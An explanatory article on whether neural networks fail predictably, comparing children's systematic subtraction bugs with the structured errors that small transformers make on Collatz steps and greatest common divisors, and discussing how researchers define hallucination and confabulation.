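# Do neural networks fail in predictable ways? What wrong answers reveal about what a network has learned

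## Predictable errors, random errors and hallucination: the terms and the question

Error analysis is the study of wrong answers as evidence of how they were produced. Teachers and psychologists have applied it to children's arithmetic since at least the 1920s. Researchers now apply it to neural networks, computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Nobody writes down the procedure a network ends up following, so its mistakes are one of the few sources of evidence about it.

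A pupil answers 25 to 52 − 37. The right answer is 15, but the pupil took the smaller digit from the larger in each column (7 − 2 = 5, 5 − 3 = 2) instead of borrowing. A second pupil, who has no idea how to subtract, writes 83. Both answers are wrong, but a teacher can learn far more from the 25 than from the 83, which gives no basis for predicting the second pupil's next answer. The first pupil works column by column, knows the number facts and has one faulty rule. The teacher can therefore predict that this pupil will answer 24 to 61 − 45 and will get 58 − 23 right.

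### Bugs in children's subtraction

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton turned this into a method in 1978. *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* (VanLehn, 1985) describes how they wrote the correct procedure in a formal notation and then made one or more small changes to it, such as deleting a rule. They called each change a bug. If a pupil makes no careless slips, the altered procedure reproduces the pupil's answers on a whole test, digit for digit.

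*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), an earlier report by the same group, describes a program that diagnosed pupils' subtraction errors. The program represented subtraction as a set of linked sub-procedures (borrow, find the difference in a column, look up a number fact), each with a correct version and, on average, two or three faulty ones. To diagnose a pupil, it switched in the faulty versions singly and in combination, worked the same problems, and noted which versions gave the pupil's answers. For instance, the smaller-from-larger bug gives 14222 for 15300 − 9522, instead of 5778.

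One pupil in that report spent much of a school year with a teacher who thought the pupil's errors were random. Brown and colleagues thought so too, until they noticed how many ones the answers contained. Whenever a column came to ten or more, the pupil wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. So 2975 + 1828 became 3191: 5 + 8 is 13, write 1; 7 + 2 is 9; 9 + 8 is 17, write 1; 2 + 1 is 3. The pupil did the same thing in multiplication.

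A single wrong answer rarely shows which bug produced it. The 25 above could equally come from a pupil who does borrow but forgets to reduce the tens digit afterwards (12 − 7 = 5, 5 − 3 = 2). A second problem, 53 − 37, separates the two, because the first bug gives 24 and the second gives 26. Brown and colleagues built a game, BUGGY, to teach this to teachers, who had to diagnose a simulated pupil. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and decided, after a couple more sums, that the pupil was adding the carry digit to the units digit in each column. Their rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, but the simulated pupil answered 15. That answer fits a different rule, adding up every digit in the problem, which also gives 13 for 17 + 5.

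This is why Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, accepted a bug only when it generated a pupil's answers to an entire test. They also wanted to know why children have the bugs they have and not others. They proposed that a pupil who lacks a step of the procedure gets stuck, improvises a patch and carries on. A good theory had to generate the bugs that children show and, just as important, avoid generating absurd ones that no child shows.

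The method had limits that also matter for networks. VanLehn stressed that a bug is a notation for a systematic error and does not explain it. Bugs can also vanish or turn into other bugs, sometimes mid-test. VanLehn counted 76 different subtraction bugs in data from thousands of pupils, but Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, put the share of children such programs could not diagnose at about half. The rival model in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* accounts for about two-thirds of the errors in over 1,500 problems, excluding misremembered number facts, and offers a simpler explanation of Brown and Burton's own data. A system by Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, reproduced 86% of the answers with clear systematic mistakes, but only 13% of the answers had such mistakes.

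### Neural networks, transformers and tokens

A neural network is a long calculation containing anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and puts out another list. A training program sets the adjustable numbers. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. It repeats this process, often for many millions of examples, and no one supplies the steps that lead from input to output.

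Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A program first splits the input into tokens, which for a language model are words or pieces of words. For a network that does arithmetic they can be single digits, so that 52 becomes two tokens, 5 and 2. In each layer, the transformer combines information from different positions in the sequence. It produces its answer one token at a time, by computing a probability for every token that could come next. The program running it can always pick the most probable token, which makes the answer repeatable, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case two attempts at the same question may produce different answers.

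Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers on a single arithmetic function. Each training example paired a question with its one right answer, computed by a short, known procedure. The researcher is therefore much like the teacher marking subtraction, and can compare a wrong output with both the right answer and what the procedure would give if it were slightly altered.

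A large language model is trained differently, in two stages. In pretraining it learns the distribution of language in a huge body of text, and post-training then refines its behaviour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pretraining text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Arithmetic is only one of very many things the model learns, and no single procedure produced its training examples. A wrong sum may therefore come from a mistake in the training text, a misread question or a guess, as well as from a faulty procedure. The model can also reply that it does not know, which the small arithmetic network cannot do.

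### What "predictable" can mean

An error can be predictable in three easily confused respects: which inputs the network will get wrong, what wrong answer it will give, and whether it will fail on a given attempt.

A pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug is predictable in all three ways. Brown and VanLehn meant the first two when they wrote that ascribing a bug to someone predicts both which problems they will get wrong and the digits of their answers. But a pupil can be predictable in one way and not another. If a pupil has never learned to borrow and writes down any number when a problem requires it, the teacher knows exactly which problems will go wrong but can't predict the answers. Another pupil borrows correctly nine times in ten and otherwise takes the smaller digit from the larger, so the teacher knows what the wrong answer will look like, but not when it will come. Psychologists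 call a lapse of attention a slip, and Brown and VanLehn distinguished slips from bugs.

A network that always picks the most probable token gives the same output for the same input, so it fails on either every attempt at a question or none. A language model that draws its tokens at random can fail on some attempts and succeed on others. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the most-probable-token answer is wrong and 15 further random attempts all mean the same thing as that answer. This consistency is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only one question. A model could give the same invented birthday sixteen times even though nobody could have worked out that date from the question.

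### Hallucination and confabulation

Researchers use "hallucination" in several incompatible senses. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the word entered this literature through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Work on summaries then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one, and it later spread to factual errors in general. In their example, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage, so a researcher who works on summaries might count it as a hallucination, while one who works on factual questions might not.

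Hallucination now usually means a confident false output. Kalai and colleagues write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". For example, they asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when the real date is in autumn. Researchers have not settled on this definition, however. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

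*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower class of error called confabulation. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). The definition excludes errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, and systematic failures of reasoning. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, a confident error that persists however the question is rephrased or the program draws tokens. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The older sense is more useful here because it isolates the third kind of unpredictability, that of errors that may not recur.

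The content of a confabulation is not necessarily random. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Chance determines which answer appears, but the wrong one differs from the right one by a single letter.

Charton and Narayanan use yet another definition, in which a network hallucinates when it fails and its output is irrelevant, a number with no connection to the right answer, like the 83 in the subtraction example. This is close to the original sense from machine translation. Their networks have no way to express doubt, so in the general sense every wrong number they produce could count as a hallucination, however close it is to the right answer. When Charton and Narayanan write that hallucination almost never happens, they mean that the wrong numbers are related to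 the right ones, not that the networks rarely state falsehoods.

### Structured errors and the chance baseline

A structured error is a wrong answer that a stated rule predicts from the input better than chance. A principled failure is a special case in which the wrong answer equals the output of a correct procedure run with one wrong setting. For example, someone asked to double 3 five times might answer 48, the result of doubling it four times, instead of 96. A pupil who answers every subtraction problem by copying the larger number makes perfectly predictable errors, but they are not principled failures because the pupil is not subtracting at all.

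To judge whether a rule predicts wrong answers better than chance, we need a chance baseline, which is how often a pattern would appear among wrong answers if the network, or the pupil, were guessing. Suppose that 52 out of 100 wrong answers are even. A rule that says "the wrong answers are even" then succeeds 52 times, which is about as often as it would if the answers were guesses. A rule that names the exact wrong answer and succeeds 52 times in 100 does far better than chance, because someone who guesses among the two-digit numbers would hit a particular wrong one about once in 90 tries.

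The baseline depends on what we assume the guesser knows. If a pupil can see that 52 − 37 is between 10 and 30, and guesses from 10 to 30, there are 20 possible wrong answers, so a wrong guess will be 25 one time in 20. A careful test assumes the guesser has this kind of partial knowledge. In Charton and Narayanan's task the right answer is always odd, so every even output is an error. A network that guessed at parity would produce even outputs half the time, so any rule about even outputs has to beat that rate.

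### The claim and what would test it

Charton and Narayanan conclude that their networks "fail in principled ways instead of hallucinating". In most failures, they say, the arithmetic is right but the network has repeated a step the wrong number of times. They also claim that the pattern of successes and failures gives a full account of the algorithms the networks learned, and they hope the approach will help explain language models.

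The claim that a network's wrong answers follow a rule is about outputs, while the claim that the network computes its answers by something like the procedure in that rule is about mechanism. The claim about outputs is fairly easy to check. It gains support if a rule fixed beforehand predicts exact wrong answers on new inputs far more often than chance would. It loses support if most failures fall outside the rule, or if the rule needs a new exception for each batch of errors. VanLehn had a similar worry about computer models of human thinking, that when the theorist supplies a complicated program to make the model fit, the fit is due to the program.

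The claim about mechanism needs more evidence, as the team playing BUGGY found out. It gains support if rival procedures would have produced different wrong answers and those answers do not appear. It gains more if researchers can find the quantity the rule refers to inside the network, and changing that quantity changes the answer as the rule predicts. A simpler rule that fits equally well would count against the claim, as would evidence that the pattern comes from how the task writes its numbers or from regularities in the training examples unrelated to the procedure. The claim is harder to support for language models, because an error that appears in only some attempts at the same question cannot be the fixed output of a faulty procedure alone.

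## The Collatz experiment: right arithmetic, wrong loop length

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it, adds 1 and halves the result if it is odd. Starting from 11, this gives 17, 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz proposed in 1937 that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for all starting numbers up to 2^71, but ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, still listed the general claim as open in autumn 2026.

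Charton and Narayanan used the Collatz problem to test networks and did not try to settle the conjecture. They wanted a function that a short program computes exactly, but in which the number of repetitions depends on the input. To learn such a function, a network has to get both the arithmetic and the number of repetitions right.

### The long Collatz step

A long Collatz step takes an odd number n to another odd number, which Charton and Narayanan write as κ(n). It has two loops:

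1. Replace n by (3n + 1)/2, and repeat until the result is even. This takes k up-steps.
2. Halve the result, and repeat until it is odd. This takes k' halvings.

For n = 11 there are two up-steps (11 → 17 → 26) and one halving (26 → 13), so k = 2, k' = 1 and κ(11) = 13.

Both loops collapse into one formula. Any odd n equals 2^k × m − 1 for some odd m, and each up-step swaps one factor of 2 for a factor of 3. After k up-steps the number is therefore 3^k × m − 1, which is even, and the halvings divide it by 2^k'. In terms of n:

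κ(n) = ((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k'

The formula is simple once k and k' are known, but both depend on n. The function also takes 23.5 million different values over the first 50 million odd numbers, so a network cannot do well by sorting its inputs into a few groups and memorising one answer for each.

### Fifty-six networks, one for each base

The base of a number system is the number of different digits it uses. In base 10, the digits 1, 4, 9 stand for 1 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 9. In base 27, the same number has two digits, 5 and 14, because 5 × 27 + 14 = 149. Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, with each digit as a single token. Each transformer had a four-layer encoder that processed the digits of n and a one-layer decoder that wrote the digits of κ(n) one at a time.

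Each network trained on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10^12, each paired with its correct answer. These were fewer than one in a thousand of the odd numbers in that range, so almost every test question was new to the network. After every 300,000 examples, Charton and Narayanan tested the network on 100,000 random inputs and counted an answer as right only if every digit matched.

The training program worked only with digits. Charton's slides on the experiment, *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, compare the task to translation because the network trains on pairs of digit strings and learns to imitate them. Training gives no credit for a wrong answer that is a simple multiple of the right one.

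The networks for bases 16, 24 and 32 got 99.7% of the test questions right. Nearly every even base reached at least 88%. Most odd bases stayed below 83%, with base 11 at 37% and base 3 at 25%. By contrast, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on single Collatz steps in six even bases, and all six reached full accuracy with enough data.

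### Why accuracy rises in the same steps in every base

Accuracy rose in jumps, with level stretches between them. The levels were the same whatever the base: about 25%, 37%, 55%, 71%, 81%, 88% and 92%. Networks at the same level also succeeded and failed on the same inputs. Charton and Narayanan gave the base-15 and base-17 networks, both about 82% accurate, the same 100,000 questions. Both were right on 80,997 and wrong on 16,955. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been wrong together on only about 3,200.

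Whether a network got an input right depended on the input's last few binary digits, even when the network never saw a number in binary. The base-11 network was at least 96% accurate on numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011, and less than 1% accurate on all others.

The reason is that the last binary digits of n determine both loop lengths. The length k is the number of ones at the end of n in binary, because n + 1 = 2^k × m with m odd, so n + 1 ends in exactly k zeros. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, which ends in two ones, so it takes two up-steps.

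The rule for k' is less obvious. After the up-steps, the number is 3^k × m − 1. We can halve it j times if 3^k × m leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^j. Because 3^k is odd, exactly one j-digit binary ending of m meets this condition. Each further halving therefore requires one more binary digit of n to have a particular value, and the halvings stop at the first digit that doesn't match. The last k + k' + 1 binary digits of n determine both loop lengths.

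Charton and Narayanan proved a theorem that gives the required binary digits for every k. For k = 1 they alternate, …010101. For k = 2 they are the block 111000 repeated indefinitely, followed by 11. k' equals the number of digits of n that match the pattern, counting from the right until the first mismatch, minus k. For example, 35 is 100011 in binary, so k = 2. It matches …11100011 on six digits (counting leading zeros, the seventh is 0 instead of 1), so k' = 6 − 2 = 4. Direct calculation confirms this: 35 → 53 → 80, then 40, 20, 10 and 5. In a later talk, *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton relates the theorem to a 2006 result by Kontorovich and Sinai.

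The theorem also gives the frequency of each pair of loop lengths. Each pair fixes k + k' + 1 binary digits of n. The last digit is always 1 because n is odd, so the pair occurs for a fraction 2^−(k + k') of the odd numbers. Adding these fractions in the order the networks learned the pairs gives the accuracy levels.

| Pairs (k, k') added | Binary endings | Share of inputs added | Total | Measured accuracy of one network |
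|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 001 | 25% | 25% | 24.8% (base 3) |
| (2, 1) | 1011 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.3% (base 11) |
| (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 | 18.75% | 56.25% | 55.4% (base 5) |
| (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 15.6% | 71.9% | 71.4% (base 27) |
| (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) | 110101, 000011, 110111, 0011111 | 10.9% | 82.8% | 82.6% (base 9) |

Charton and Narayanan describe the order of learning in two ways, as increasing k + k' and as learning to distinguish inputs by one more binary digit at a time. The second fits the table better, since the networks learn (3, 1) together with (1, 2) and before (2, 2), which does not quite follow the order of k + k'. A network at the 56% level treats all numbers with the same last three binary digits alike. It uses (1, 1) for numbers ending in 001, (1, 2) for 101, (2, 1) for 011 and (3, 1) for 111. To reach 72%, it has to use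 a fourth digit. At each level, the pair it uses for an ending is the most common pair among the numbers with that ending.

The same base can reach different levels in different training runs. In a second set of runs on the ordinary training data, base 7 reached 37% instead of 70%, and base 15 reached 71% instead of 82%. Most accuracies in those runs were still close to the levels in the table, so the levels are a more reliable finding than the ranking of the bases.

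### Power-of-two errors in odd bases

The table shows which inputs a network gets right. Charton and Narayanan then examined its errors by dividing each wrong prediction by the correct answer.

The right answer is always odd, but the odd-base networks predicted many even numbers. In base 27, 25,082 of the 100,000 predictions were even. These made up 88% of the errors, far above the 50% expected from guessing at parity.

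In about 70% of the odd-base networks' failures, the prediction was too large by a factor of exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2. The network had applied the right number of up-steps but too few halvings. Most of these numbers have at least ten digits, so a guess based only on the answer's rough size would almost never be an exact multiple of it.

The errors follow a rule. In base 27, the network handles up to three halvings when k = 1, two when k = 2, and one when k = 3 or 4. If an input with one of these values of k needs more halvings, the network uses the maximum for that k. These inputs account for 99.9% of the base-27 power-of-two errors, and the network makes a power-of-two error on 99% of them.

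Most of the test inputs were twelve-digit numbers, but a smaller one, n = 149, is easier to follow. In binary 149 is 10010101, which ends in a single 1, so k = 1. One up-step gives (3 × 149 + 1)/2 = 224. Five halvings then give 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so k' = 5 and the answer is 7. A network that stops after three halvings gives 28, which is 2^(5 − 3) = 4 times the right answer. In base 27 the right answer is the single digit 7, while 28 is the two digits 1 and 1, so someone comparing the digits would see no connection between them.

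For 37, which is 100101 in binary, one up-step gives 56, and three halvings give 28, 14 and 7, so a network that uses three halvings is right. The last four binary digits of both 37 and 149 are 0101. A network that uses only those four digits must use the same loop lengths for both numbers, and three is the most common number of halvings for that ending.

The rule can also be tested against the overall counts. According to the theorem, 21.9% of all odd numbers have a value of k that the base-27 network handles but need more halvings than it handles for that k. Power-of-two errors made up 21.6% of its predictions. In base 3, only a third of the errors are exact powers of 2, as the rule predicts. That network applies one up-step and one halving to every input. The quarter of inputs with k = 1 and k' above 1 produce the power-of-two errors, and the half with k above 1 produce errors of another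 kind.

Power-of-two errors therefore count as principled failures without any rounding or approximation.

### Near power-of-two errors in even bases

The even-base networks made similar errors, but the pattern was less exact. Every answer in the training set was odd, which in an even base means that its last digit was odd. The networks learned to end nearly every answer with an odd digit. Applying too few halvings gives an even number, but when the networks made this mistake, they produced an odd number close to it instead.

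The base-26 network made 10,675 errors on the 100,000 test questions. Only 328 of the wrong answers were exactly a power of 2 times the right answer, but another 6,004, or 56%, were within 0.1% of such a multiple. A guesser who knew only the rough size of the answer would come that close about 0.3% of the time. In 80% of these near misses, the prediction differed from the exact multiple by 1, 13 or 13², where 13 is half the base. In base 38, the usual differences were 1, 19 and 19².

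Another 2,322 of the base-26 errors were too small by a further factor of about 26, because the network stopped one digit early. Dropping the last digit of a base-26 number divides it by about 26, just as dropping the last digit of 1,093 divides it by about 10, giving 109. In 215 cases the network stopped two digits early. The near misses and cut-off answers together make up about 80% of the errors in base 26. Charton and Narayanan report 82% for base 22 and 78% for base 38.

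These errors occurred on the inputs that the rule for odd bases picks out, where the network handles the value of k but k' is too large. A wrong loop length therefore explains the factor of 2, 4 or 8 well. But it does not explain the extra 13 or the missing digit, which depend on the base and on the training answers all being odd. Only 3% of the base-26 network's errors exactly match the output of the correct procedure with too few halvings.

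### Hard errors

Most of the remaining errors occur when n needs more up-steps than the network can handle for any number of halvings. Charton and Narayanan call these hard errors. In most of them, the network uses the largest k it can handle and k' = 1. Each missing up-step multiplies the result by about 2/3, and each missing halving multiplies it by 2, so the ratios cluster around 2/3, 4/9, 4/3 and other products of these factors.

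The base-26 network handles up to six up-steps. The number 127 is 1111111 in binary, so it needs seven: 127 → 191 → 287 → 431 → 647 → 971 → 1,457 → 2,186. One halving then gives the correct answer, 1,093. With k = 6 and k' = 1, the formula gives ((3/2)^6 × 128 − 1)/2 = 728.5, which is almost exactly 2/3 of 1,093. The network has to output a whole number, so it would write something nearby, such as 728 or 729.

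Hard errors fit the description "right arithmetic, wrong loop length" less well than power-of-two errors do, as the half shows. A program that ran the two loops and stopped the first one early would reach 1,457, which it could not halve because it is odd. The network's output matches the formula with the wrong numbers put in, and only approximately. Hard errors can also involve two wrong settings, because the network uses k' = 1 however many halvings the input needs.

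Among the 100,000 test inputs in base 26, 1,545 needed more than six up-steps, and the network got all of them wrong. Charton and Narayanan classed 1,473 of these as hard errors. In 638 of them k was too small by 1, in 319 by 2, in 185 by 3 and in 65 by 4. Errors with k = 6 and k' = 1 make up 82% of the hard errors. Charton and Narayanan say that most of the others follow similar patterns, but the cases they list (66 with k = 7, 13 with k = 8 and 8 with k' = 2) cover only 87 of the 289 they count as remaining. The main rule accounts for 86% of the hard errors in base 38, 90% in base 19 and 92% in base 27.

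### What "over 90%", "about 90%" and "97%" cover

Charton and Narayanan give three different figures for the share of errors they can explain. In the abstract, "over 90%" is the share of failures in which the network does the correct calculation with a wrong loop length. At the start of the error analysis, "about 90%" is the share of errors covered by one general rule, which also covers nearly all the correct predictions. Under that rule, a network that can handle the right k uses it, with the largest k' it can handle for that k. Otherwise, it uses its largest k and a single halving. In the discussion, 97% is the average across models of the share of predictions that match the formula's output for predictable loop lengths, within small rounding errors.

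The counts for individual bases suggest why the figures differ. In base 27, exact power-of-two errors make up 75.5% of all errors, and the rule for hard errors covers 92% of the rest, for a total of about 98%. The same calculation gives 97% for base 19. For base 26, the total is about 94%, and only if near misses and cut-off answers are included. So 97% fairly describes these odd bases, but "over 90%" is safer for odd and even bases together.

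They also write that their rules account for more than 99% of predictions when k is within the network's range. This figure includes correct predictions, so it is not the share of errors that the rules explain.

### The most accurate networks fail differently

None of these rules explains the errors of the best networks. On 100,000 questions, the base-24 network made 243 errors and the base-32 network made 265. The inputs that cause these errors are easy to predict because they have large loop lengths, as in the other bases. The base-24 network always failed when k was 11 or more. When k was 9, it got 41 of 55 inputs right if k' was 1, 5 of 31 if k' was 2, and none if k' was larger.

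In base 24, 46% of the wrong answers were within 0.1% of the right answer, 84% within 1% and 93% within 3%. In base 32, 93% were within 1%. A wrong loop length would cause much larger errors. One missing halving doubles the answer, and one missing up-step lowers it by a third. If k is off by eleven steps or fewer, no number of extra or missing halvings brings the answer within 3% of the correct one.

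The pattern of correct and wrong digits looks more like the right loop lengths with faulty arithmetic in the middle, the reverse of the paper's main finding. In one base-24 example, the right answer is 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1 and the network wrote 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 8, 8, 2, 20, 1. Only the sixth and seventh digits are wrong. On average, about half the digits were correct, split almost equally between the beginning and the end of the number. The networks for different bases also gave different wrong answers to the same inputs.

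Charton and Narayanan report these near misses and take them as evidence against hallucination, as they define it, because the outputs are clearly related to the right answers. This is reasonable, but a wrong answer that is usually within 1% of the right one is only roughly predictable, and nobody has given a rule for which middle digits will be wrong. Charton said in a later talk that the two loop-length rules account for more than 90% of errors "in all bases", but in the paper the best-performing bases are an exception.

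These errors hardly affect a total over all the networks, because the base-3 network alone made about 75,000 errors on a test of the same size. But these few errors matter for extending the result to more capable systems, because wrong loop lengths best explain the errors of the networks that fail most often.

### Changing the task and the training data

Charton and Narayanan also changed parts of the experiment to find out what made the task hard.

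They first removed the second loop and trained networks to give the number reached after the up-steps. Accuracy was higher on average but still rose in steps, at 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on, which are the shares of odd numbers with k up to 1, 2, 3 and so on. The base-13 network, which reached 50%, applied a single up-step to almost every input. The stepwise pattern therefore does not depend on two loops.

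Next they asked the networks for only the two loop lengths, without the arithmetic. In bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 the networks were perfect. In those bases the last few digits of the input directly give its last binary digits, so the loop lengths are easy to read off. In most other bases the networks did worse than on the full task, even though the full task seems to require the loop lengths too. The base-30 and base-46 networks got about 56% right, compared with roughly 90% on the full task. Every odd-base network gave k = 1 and k' = 1 for every input and stayed at 25%.

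Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck. Always answering "1, 1" gets both numbers right a quarter of the time and at least one right three-quarters of the time, so small changes to the network bring little improvement. The full task has no such easy constant answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Odd-base networks trained on the full task did treat inputs differently according to their loop lengths, so a network's failure to output a quantity is poor evidence that it could not learn to use that quantity.

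Another possibility was that the networks learned short loops first because short loops are common. Only 1 odd number in 16 has k of 5 or more. To test this, Charton and Narayanan trained new networks on data in which every k from 1 to 16 was equally frequent, and others on data in which large values were less common but still heavily over-represented. They tested both on ordinary random numbers. Accuracy in odd bases fell to 1.3% or less. Results in even bases were mixed. With equal frequencies, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 49.3% in base 50 but rose from 99.7% to 100% in base 24.

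So the uneven frequencies help odd-base networks start learning, perhaps because a network can first learn one very common case and then refine it. In base 24, they seem to hurt performance on the longest loops. The ordinary network always failed on inputs with k of 11 or more. Balanced data improved the results, which suggests that the network had seen too few long loops, rather than that it was too small to learn them.

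Finally, Charton and Narayanan tested whether the Collatz networks begin by converting their input to binary, which would explain why binary endings matter in every base. They trained 108 networks to convert numbers between bases, using 700 million examples for each. Only eight reached 98% accuracy. Six of these converted base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, and two converted base 12 to base 24. Networks converting base 4 to base 24 reached 47%, those converting base 36 to base 24 reached 11% and 1%, and all the others were below 0.2%. Charton and Narayanan concluded that the Collatz networks do not first convert the whole number to binary.

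That does not explain how a network using an odd base can distinguish binary endings at all. In base 24, the last digit alone determines the last three binary digits, because 24 is divisible by 8, but in base 27 they depend on every digit. One way to find them is to multiply the base-27 digits, from right to left, by 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on, add the results, and take the remainder on division by 8. For 149, whose base-27 digits are 5 and 14, this gives 14 + 3 × 5 = 29, which leaves 5, or 101 in binary. Earlier research found that transformers struggle with sums of this kind.

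The conversion test required a network to produce every digit of the new number, which is far more than the long Collatz step requires. A base-27 network at the 71% level needs only the last few binary digits to choose its loop lengths, and it could have learned to find those without being able to convert the rest. Charton and Narayanan compared only inputs and outputs, so their results cannot show whether it did, and they describe the odd-base networks' method as a mystery.

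## Other networks trained on a single task: greatest common divisors, matrices and counterexamples

Before the Collatz study, Charton had used the same approach on matrices in 2022 and on greatest common divisors in 2024. Both times, a few simple statements described most of the failures. Other researchers have trained networks on equally simple tasks and found errors that reflect only how common each answer was in training, or that follow no known rule.

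### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. For 24 and 36, it is 12. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2024) trained four-layer transformers on pairs of random numbers up to a million, written in 20 different bases. He then tested each network on 100,000 random pairs and on a second set in which every GCD from 1 to 100 appeared about 1,000 times.

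The second test was necessary because most random pairs have a small GCD. The fraction of pairs with GCD k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1, 15% for k = 2 and 0.4% for k = 12. A network can therefore score well on random pairs after learning very few GCDs. The base-10 network got 84.7% of random pairs right but had learned only 13 of the GCDs up to 100. The best network, which used base 420, got 96.8% right and had learned 38.

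Three rules describe the networks' answers:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer. This holds for 99.9% of pairs.
2. The GCDs a network gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10 they are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest number on this list that divides it.

The base-10 network answers 4 for 24 and 36, whose GCD is 12, because 4 is the largest number on its list that divides 12. It gives the same answer for every other pair with GCD 12. It answers 5 when the GCD is 15, 10 when it is 30, and 1 when it is 7.

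A random guess among the five wrong divisors of 12 (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) would be 4 one time in five. The network gave 4 on practically all of the roughly 1,000 test pairs. The rules are less impressive in a prime base such as 31, where the list contains only 1 and 31. The network therefore answers 1 to nearly everything, and its 61% accuracy is just the share of pairs with GCD 1.

The rules also predict overall accuracy. The base-10 network should succeed on exactly those pairs whose GCD has no prime factors except 2 and 5. These make up 84.4% of all pairs (6/π² × 4/3 × 25/24), close to the measured 84.7%. In base 15, the same calculation gives 71.2%, against a measured 71.7%. Charton's formula gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, but it combines the two primes incorrectly, so the rules fit better than the published comparison suggests.

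These errors are principled failures. A program that tries every number on a list and keeps the largest one that divides both inputs will always find the GCD if the list is complete, but with the shorter list it gives the same wrong answers as the network. Charton likens this method to a sieve and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which finds the GCD by repeated division.

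The list depends on the base in which the numbers are written. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4, but divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. In large bases such as 210 and 420, networks learned only the divisors that the last two digits reveal. Charton makes this claim about networks generally, but the base-10 network also learned 16, and checking divisibility by 16 requires the last four digits.

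With longer training, networks using large bases sometimes learned other primes, and did so suddenly. The base-1000 network had learned 13 GCDs after 84 epochs (of 300,000 examples each) and then made no progress for about 100 more. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220 it had learned 22 GCDs and could combine 3 with most of the divisors it had learned earlier. The first and third rules still held after 3 had been learned.

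The pattern does not depend on the size or type of network. In base 30, transformers with 300,000 adjustable numbers did as well as those with 714 million. Two older designs, which read their input one token at a time, gave similar results.

The choice of training pairs mattered much more. When Charton drew the numbers on a logarithmic scale, so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, the networks learned many more GCDs. They improved further when he also made large GCDs more common.

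| Training pairs | GCDs up to 100 learned in base 10 | Most learned in any base | Do the rules hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 13 | 38 | Yes |
| Numbers on a logarithmic scale | 48 | 73 | Yes, except while the network is learning a new divisor |
| Numbers and GCDs both on a logarithmic scale | 65 | 91 | Yes |
| Random numbers, with all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common | 17 | 99 | No |

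### When every answer is equally common

Although Charton reports that making all GCDs equally common breaks the explanation, in base 10 it breaks only part of it. The network still grouped pairs as before, but the answer for a group could change from one epoch to the next. Pairs with GCD 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 or 13, for instance, all got the same answer, because none of these numbers is divisible by 2 or 5. That answer was 1 after epoch 266, either 11 or 19 after epoch 267, then 73, then 7, then 13. The network's accuracy on random pairs was 81% after epoch 266, 6% after 267 and 4% after 268.

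All of those answers belong to the group. Among ordinary random pairs, 1 is by far the most common GCD in the group, so it is the best guess. In the balanced training set, the group's 40 GCDs were equally common, so no guess was better than another. The network probably gave all 40 nearly the same probability, so a slight change in its adjustable numbers was enough to make a different one the most probable.

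Under the third rule, the network gives the largest known divisor. Whenever small GCDs are more common than large ones, this is also the most common GCD among the pairs the network cannot tell apart. With balanced data, the two were no longer the same, and the network stopped giving the largest known divisor. It had learned how to group the pairs, and the answer for each group came from the training frequencies. The Collatz networks did something similar when they used the most common loop lengths for each binary ending.

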